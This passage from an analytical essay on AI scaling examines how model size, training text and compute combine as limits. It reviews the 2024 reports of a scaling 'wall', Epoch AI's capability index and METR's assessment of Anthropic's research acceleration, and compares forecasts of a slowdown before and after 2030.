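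Videau and colleagues note that the joint formula Kaplan's team published in 2020 also had an outer exponent, of about 0.1, which is close to the value in the bottom row of the table. Two years later, Hoffmann's team replaced that formula with a plain sum, the Chinchilla formula, and most later work did the same.

For the largest runs, the new formula reduced the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7% on three models well beyond the team's own set of runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on seven models beyond the older set. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also found that the effects of size and text do not fully separate, and that an interaction exponent helps most when a model has far too much of one input.

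No single value of k seems to hold everywhere. Videau and colleagues got values of 0.77 to 0.90 on program code and on the original Chinchilla measurements, much closer to the value that gives a sum. They also warn that a change in k can be offset by a change in the fitted floor. When they let k vary on one set of runs, the fitted floor fell from 0.45 to 0.03. They don't take this to mean that the floor has vanished. Their runs were too small to distinguish a constant floor from a penalty that shrinks very slowly.

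### Majumdar's theory of bottlenecks and ceilings

Subhabrata Majumdar of the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore has proposed the bottom row of the table as a law. According to Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*,

loss = floor + the larger of A/N^α and B/D^β

The derivation treats what a model can learn as a long list of patterns, ordered by importance. The amount of training text limits how far down the list the model can learn, and the model's size limits how many patterns it can store. If there is enough text to learn 400 patterns and room to store 1,000, the model learns the first 400, and its loss above the floor is the combined weight of all the patterns after those. Doubling the model's size would not reduce that loss. If the derivation is right, more of one input can't make up for too little of the other, and whichever allows fewer patterns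 is a bottleneck in the strict sense.

The theory also includes ceilings, one for each task. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

X is the prompt and Y is the output the user wants. H(Y), the entropy, is the uncertainty about that output before the prompt is read. I(X;Y), the mutual information, is the amount of that uncertainty the prompt removes. R* is therefore the share of it that the prompt can remove.

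Suppose a company wants an email that could take any of eight equally likely forms, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. The request settles 1 bit. The company's style guide, which the model hasn't seen, would settle another. The last bit depends on the taste of whoever reads the email. With the request alone, the ceiling is one-third. Giving the model the style guide would raise it to two-thirds, and no other information would raise it further.

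Majumdar accordingly splits the gap below a perfect score into a resolvable part and a subjective part:

1 − R* = δr + δu

Retrieved documents, examples and tools can close the resolvable part of the gap, δr, but nothing closes the subjective part, δu. Both parts are zero in arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs. Factual questions and medical diagnosis have only a resolvable gap, because the right answer exists but the prompt may lack the facts needed to find it. Creative writing and open-ended advice also have a subjective gap. The floor on loss is then an average over all the tasks in the training mixture, and part of it would disappear if the model had more context. More parameters or training text would not remove that part, so context is a further input that they can't replace.

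The ceiling follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. A model's only input is the prompt, so its output can't contain more information about the wanted answer than the prompt does, whatever the model's architecture or size.

But R* measures information, not success. A request for a poem may have thousands of good answers, so a low R* means that a model can't guess which poem a particular author wrote, though it may still write a good one. For programs, Majumdar treats all versions that pass the same tests as one answer, so the ceiling depends on which programs count as the same. A ceiling of 1 doesn't guarantee success either because, as Majumdar notes, a problem can have exactly one answer that no computer could find in a reasonable time.

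The scaling law has a weaker basis. It assumes that the importance of patterns declines as a power law, and that the patterns most useful for the tasks are also the most common in the text. It also assumes that a network learns as kernel regression does, which Cagnetta and colleagues objected to in earlier theories, and that a model has a fixed budget for storing patterns, with weaker patterns taking up more of it. Majumdar cites evidence for some of these assumptions from simpler systems, but they remain assumptions for large language models.

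Even with them, the proof hardly distinguishes a maximum from a sum. When the two penalties are similar, it determines their size only up to a constant factor, and their sum is never more than twice the larger one. Majumdar uses this to present the Chinchilla formula as a special case for balanced runs. But the maximum and the sum differ most in balanced runs, and the constants A and B have to compensate for the difference.

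The fitted exponents are also a problem for the theory, which predicts that the ratio of the size exponent to the data exponent is ν/(d(ν + 1)), where ν measures how steeply the strength of successive patterns declines and d, which is at least 1, depends on the architecture. The ratio must therefore be below 1, but Hoffmann's exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 give 1.21. The refitted exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, give 0.95, which Majumdar considers consistent with the theory. Even with d at its minimum of 1, that ratio requires a ν of about 19. If the power law held from the strongest pattern onward, the second pattern would be more than 500,000 times weaker than the first, which seems implausible for language. Majumdar also roughly estimates that d is about 2 for transformers, which would keep the ratio below 0.5.

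Majumdar runs two small numerical illustrations on a laptop. One compares benchmarks on which the best models now score about the same. Their top scores in mathematics are nearly perfect, while scores on most of the seven writing benchmarks have levelled off well below full marks. One would expect this pattern from the ceilings, but a writing score also depends on how the judges use their scale. The other illustration measures how strongly the tokens in an answer depend on one another. Neither compares the proposed law with training losses, so the experiments by Xu's and Videau's teams are better evidence about it. Those experiments support an interaction between size and text, though not a strict maximum.

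### What compute and money can buy

Supporters of a single limit have a good reply, which is that inputs can share one limit even if they can't replace each other in the formula. A baker can't use eggs instead of flour, but the same money buys both. Developers can use compute to train repeatedly on old text, generate synthetic text, and search through many attempts until a checker accepts one. They can use money to buy compute, including the chips and power behind it. On this account, the apparently separate limits reflect a single budget, and progress gets steadily more expensive without reaching any of them separately.

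Extra compute can make up for some missing text, but the measured gains are limited. Xu and colleagues had their models predict each passage twice, once from the ordinary text and once from a copy with random tokens hidden. This takes more compute per step and discourages memorising. At 200 to 400 million tokens, it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. That is well below the fivefold gain from an unlimited ensemble, and if demand for text kept growing at its past rate, it would outgrow the 1.3-fold gain in less than four months. Checked synthetic text may help more, but only in some subjects.

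Money is a more plausible common cause of hardware shortages. For example, the 6 gigawatts (GW) of power that Epoch AI projected for the largest run of 2030 are about 0.5% of the 1,200 GW of generating capacity in the United States. The country isn't short of electricity on that scale, though connecting so much of it to one developer's data centres is hard. Epoch AI thought that a company willing to pay for new power stations could get much more if it planned three to five years ahead. Cloud companies could also move capacity to AI from their other services if AI earned more. On Epoch AI's figures, doubling the price of a run's power infrastructure would raise the combined cost of power and chips by 29%, which would be a nuisance to a developer but wouldn't prevent the run.

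More money, however, can't finish a power station in one year if it takes four to build, shorten the minimum time per training step on existing equipment, or close Majumdar's subjective gap. Whether the limits are separate therefore depends partly on the time period. Over one year, a developer's chips, power and text are nearly fixed, so each can be a separate limit. A large enough budget can increase most of them over ten years, and they then behave more like one rising cost.

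Paying for all the inputs from a common budget also exposes them to the same risk. If investors lost confidence in the returns, orders for chips, power stations and specialised data would fall together, even if none of these inputs had become harder to produce.

### How the number of limits changes a forecast

This invented example shows how much depends on whether limits are separate. Suppose an advance has four requirements, and a forecaster gives each an 85% chance of being met.

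| How the four are related | Chance of success if all four are necessary | Chance of success if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 52% | 99.95% |
| Partly linked through funding | 72% | 90% |
| Fully linked | 85% | 85% |

In the middle row, funding has a 90% chance of arriving. If it doesn't arrive, all four requirements fail. If it does, each has an independent 94.4% chance of being met, so each still has an 85% chance overall.

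When a developer needs several inputs at once, such as chips and power, links between them improve the odds of getting enough of each, because shortages tend to coincide. Links worsen the odds when only one of several alternatives has to work, because the alternatives tend to fail together. Repetition, synthetic text and ensembles are alternative ways around a shortage of text, but all three use extra compute, so a forecaster who treats them as independent will be too confident that at least one will work.

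Requirements can also compete, since spending more of a fixed budget on one leaves less for the other three. In the extreme case where no two fail together, the chance of meeting all four is only 40%.

Making the list longer can also distort a forecast. Eight independent requirements at 85% each would all be met only 27% of the time, but chips don't become harder to get when a forecaster divides them into processors, packaging and memory. If a forecaster splits each of the four requirements into two independent halves, each half needs a probability of about 92% to keep the total at 52%. It is safer to estimate the probability of each requirement assuming the earlier ones have been met, which accounts for any links between them.

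The way inputs combine also affects when progress comes. Suppose the developer of the model with a text penalty of 0.20 nats and a size penalty of 0.10 halves the size penalty in the next two years and the text penalty in the two years after that. Under a plain sum, the loss falls by 0.05 and then by 0.10. With k at 0.4, it falls by only 0.011 and then by 0.096. In the second case, someone who extrapolated from the first two years would expect almost no further progress and miss the much larger drop that followed.

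## What happened after the reports of a wall in 2024

In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that the next models from the leading AI companies were improving less than their developers had expected. Many readers concluded that scaling had hit a wall. The rival views can now be compared with two years of subsequent results.

### What the reporters heard

OpenAI's next large model was known internally as Orion. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the press reports, anonymous employees said that Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training. But the finished model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google employees said the next Gemini was improving more slowly than expected, despite more data and computing power. Anthropic had postponed Claude 3.5 Opus, reportedly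 because it performed poorly for its size and cost, and never released it.

Part of the explanation was that unused high-quality text was getting harder to find, and pretraining on synthetic text had disappointed both OpenAI and Google. OpenAI employees said the synthetic text had made Orion too similar to earlier models.

The companies' leaders rejected the idea of a wall, with varying confidence. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote "There is no wall." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he saw no evidence of levelling off, but that progress could stop at any time and he wondered about this with every new model.

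### What the Chinchilla formula would have predicted

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Vladimir Nesov's essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that pretraining GPT-4.5 took possibly 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 15 times GPT-4's compute. Nesov inferred this from a cluster of about 100,000 H100 chips, assuming they ran at 40% of full speed for three and a half months.

The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been much bigger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4's training took 64 times as much.

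| Step | Increase in compute | Fall in loss by the Chinchilla formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 64 times | 0.17 nats |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 15 times | 0.05 nats |

These figures assume that OpenAI split compute optimally between model size and training text for the two later models. GPT-3 was trained on far too little text for its size, so some of GPT-4's improvement was a one-time gain from correcting that mistake.

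On the same assumptions, GPT-4.5 would have processed about as much text in the first quarter of its training as GPT-4 did in total. By the formula, its loss would then have been about 0.025 nats below GPT-4's, and the rest of the run would have lowered it by about another 0.025. The employees' account is therefore roughly what we would expect if the scaling law held, so the fact that this improvement was smaller than the previous one was not evidence of a new obstacle. This doesn't prove that the law held, because OpenAI published no losses and both models are far outside the range of the original fit.

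### From GPT-4.5 to the models of 2026

OpenAI had already shown a different way to improve its models before the reports appeared, when it previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. According to the press reports, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all moving effort from pretraining to fine-tuning models and using more computation to run them.

Unlike o1, GPT-4.5 was not trained to reason at length, and it was expensive to run. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o, its standard model, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July 2025. It released GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI could gain more by doing more RL on a smaller model.

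If that estimate is right, OpenAI made a better model without a larger training run. That doesn't mean larger runs had stopped helping. To test that, OpenAI would have had to give a model of GPT-4.5's size the same RL and compare the two.

When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it claimed that pretraining could still produce substantial gains. Oriol Vinyals credited the model's performance to improvements in both pretraining and later training, and wrote that there were "no walls in sight". A year earlier he had said that every improvement took exponentially more effort. Google didn't publish how much compute it used to train Gemini 3, and Vinyals was promoting a new product.

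Anthropic was just as guarded about Claude Mythos, a 2026 model that was a large advance on its predecessors. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model, quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify came from human research and that it was withholding the details because they were sensitive. The analysis lists a larger training run as another likely factor. It also cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who speculated that Anthropic had enlarged or improved pretraining in particular.

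The closest outside look at a developer's progress is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace.

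They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They tentatively estimated that Anthropic's own use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace, which is much less than 80% of the progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance would explain 0.72 of the 1.9, or about 38%. Compute could still have been contributing as much as before while something else caused the speed-up.

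METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

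### What the index of capabilities records

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 37 benchmarks, as Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, explains. It gives each model a single capability c and each benchmark a difficulty d, and fits

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

where s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Because all the benchmarks share one scale, Epoch AI can compare an old model with a new one even if they took mostly different tests.

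The scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and from its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Release | ECI | Points gained per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | about 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | about 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about 16 |

From o1 to GPT-6 Astra, the index rose by about 14 points a year, close to the 14 to 15 points in Epoch AI's fitted trend for the best models. Epoch AI dates the start of this faster trend to early 2024. Todd finds it ironic that people were saying at the time that pretraining had hit a wall. On this measure, progress accelerated before the reports appeared and did not slow down afterwards.

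Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's scores, including those of unreleased models, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a steady pace apart from a single jump at Mythos. Outsiders can therefore confirm more easily that progress continued after 2024 than that it accelerated again.

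### What an index can hide

A rising average can hide abilities that have stalled. Suppose an index averages 37 tests, and a new model gains 15 points on 32 of them and nothing on the other five. The index rises by 13 points instead of 15, so the stall in five abilities looks like slightly slower progress overall.

There are signs of uneven progress like this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which are natural targets for RL. It found none on WeirdML V2, which has models solve unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. However, WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

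Model performance can vary widely between tasks. *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 60% to nearly 100%, while a top model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. The programming scores may overstate the models' ability, because OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of its problems in training.

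Benchmarks may also overstate what models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared benchmark-based forecasts with data OpenAI and Google had released about their internal use of AI. His measure was the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For OpenAI's real research tasks, that length grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. He attributed much of the gap to selection, because benchmark designers need tasks with a clear pass or fail and real work is messier.

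Selection can also distort workplace data. If employees give a better model harder tasks, its success rate may barely change even though the model has improved. Naam's comparison also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail. Still, the comparison is good evidence that a rise in the index does not mean an equal rise in useful work.

### Why the gains can't be divided by cause

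Working out which limits developers overcame would require knowing how much of the improvement came from pretraining, RL, data and inference compute, but the necessary figures are mostly secret. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Reported sizes have stayed near 1 trillion parameters for three years, but because the frontier laboratories have stopped reporting theirs, this is weak evidence about the size of their largest models.

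Outsiders can sometimes estimate training compute from the chips used and the training time, as Nesov did for GPT-4.5. Training compute has continued to rise, according to the Stanford HAI report. But there appear to be no public estimates for comparing the closed flagship models of 2026 the way GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were compared.

METR saw more than any other outsider, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and a lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

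Even full disclosure might not allow a clean division of credit between pretraining and RL. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 tries. If RL uses 16 attempts per problem, only 0.16% of the groups of attempts will contain a success, so there is almost nothing to reinforce. Better pretraining raises the success rate to one in 20, which is still of little use to a customer, but now 56% of the groups contain a success. RL then raises the rate to 90%. Neither change would have achieved this alone, so any split of the credit between them is arbitrary.

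### How each view fared

GPT-4.5 supports the argument that the scaling laws' small exponents imply small gains from more compute. OpenAI increased the compute about 15-fold and got a modestly better model that was expensive to use. But language models kept improving, because the exponents describe only pretraining and developers found something else to scale.

These two years barely tested the claim that learning from text sets a ceiling. LeCun says that language models won't reach human-like intelligence, but no ECI score corresponds to human-like intelligence. The best models also no longer learn only by predicting text, so their progress doesn't show how far text prediction alone can go. Sutskever's version, in which models keep improving while something important stays missing, fits the record well, but it would have fit almost any outcome except a complete stall or a model that learns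 as well as a person.

The layered view held up best. In December 2024, Sutskever named agents, synthetic data and inference compute as ways past the shortage of text. Inference compute and RL together brought large gains, most of them after he spoke. Synthetic data has a weaker record, since Stanford HAI finds it is still not replacing real data in pretraining.

The prediction was fairly safe, however, because o1 had already shown that more reasoning helped. The record also fits a simpler explanation with no bottleneck. Pretraining may have been yielding its usual diminishing returns while RL had begun to offer more improvement for the same spending. If so, developers would return to larger pretraining runs once the returns on RL had fallen too. Vinyals's statement about Gemini 3 and the speculation about Mythos both suggest that they have, but only the companies know.

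### The case that scaling is running out

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, published its third report on 10 November 2026. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the panel's view that scaling powered the main advances of the past five years but is now running short of new, high-quality data, and that computing power for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

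*AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's conclusions. The first is that constraints on data and compute are "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute". The panel did not predict that AI would stall, and its last conclusion is that the next five years should surprise us as much as the past five if the pace continues. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, planned to ask in a talk about the report why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

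Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) concluded that capability is not levelling off. This differs less from the AI100 panel's account than it appears to, because the panel was writing about the supply of inputs and the AI Index about results. Results can keep improving while developers switch from a scarce input to a more plentiful one.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist on the AI100 panel, had made a stronger argument in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She contends that the relationship between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain, and points to small models that outperform much larger ones. These cases show that size alone doesn't determine quality. But the small models are usually newer, with better data and training methods, so a larger model made the same way might be better still. Comparing small and large models made the same way would test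 her thesis more directly.

The evidence on cost is more solid. Amodei said in 2024 that the latest models cost as much as $100 million to train and that the figure could reach $100 billion within a few years. Nesov estimates that a leading training system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and that its 2026 successor at Abilene, Texas, would cost $22 billion to $28 billion. The AI100 panel found that the economic effect of such investment is not yet visible in macroeconomic data or companies' returns.

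Public opposition could become a limit that is hard to remove with money. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in early November 2026. Developers can build elsewhere, so the votes don't cap the size of a training run, but they may add to the delays in finding sites and power.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

Forecasters who expect slower progress name different limits, and the dates they give depend on which limit they have in mind.

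| Forecast | Main limit | When it would slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | The cost of scaling RL and inference further | From 2027 |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | Funding for larger training systems, and natural text | From about 2029 |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Investor confidence, regulation, chips or energy | Probably not before 2030 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Data or energy | Possible before 2030, but not a firm prediction |

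The earliest forecast rests on the argument that recent gains came from a reserve that is nearly used up. Ord wrote in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, describes a similar scenario. The length of task that models can complete, as measured by METR, had recently been doubling about every three and a half months, or growing roughly elevenfold a year. If that growth came from a rapid expansion of RL, which by the post's estimate could last little more than another year, the pace might slow in 2026 and return in 2027 to the older trend of doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year.

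The slowdown that this scenario placed in 2026 doesn't appear in the ECI. METR's own measure is harder to use as a test, because many of its tasks are now too easy for the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Ord's date has not yet arrived.

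Nesov forecasts a limit on spending. The computing power of a leading training system grew about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper computation accounts for about 1.4-fold a year of this, and higher spending for the rest. Continuing the trend would require a system costing about $140 billion in 2028, which he considers just plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay without a transformative commercial success. If spending then stopped growing, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

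One reader of the essay questioned the later rate, expecting chip production and chip design together to give about 1.56-fold growth a year, which would shorten the 22 years to 17. Another thought that progress would lag behind compute because developers need time to learn how to use larger systems. That reader estimated that a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 would become obvious in the models only around 2031 or 2032.

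Nesov also expects text to run short, and sooner for mixture-of-experts models. He cites a January 2025 study which found that a model using one thirty-second of its parameters at a time needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model. Meta found 40 tokens per parameter best for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, so the sparse model would need 240 per active parameter. At that ratio, a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need 1,400 trillion, several times the usable public stock even after allowing for repetition.

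In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI reaches a more hopeful conclusion from similar trends. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of those of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. It expects synthetic data and other modalities to make up for scarce text, but the experiments with images support this assumption only weakly. Because it extrapolates only tasks on which models already improve with scale, it treats its forecast of capabilities as a minimum and doesn't predict when AI will match people at every cognitive task.

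The paper largely agrees with Nesov about the years up to 2028, but they differ on whether AI will earn enough to pay for later systems. There is some evidence for each side. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year up to 2025, while the AI100 panel saw no general return on investment in AI.

AI-assisted research could change all these dates. If AI tools let researchers find better methods faster, models could keep improving quickly even while compute grows slowly. But Epoch AI cites some evidence that developing new algorithms requires growing compute. If so, a shortage of chips or money would eventually slow the research too, however good the AI tools were. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but that it had no confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view of the possible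 obstacles several times during the assessment.
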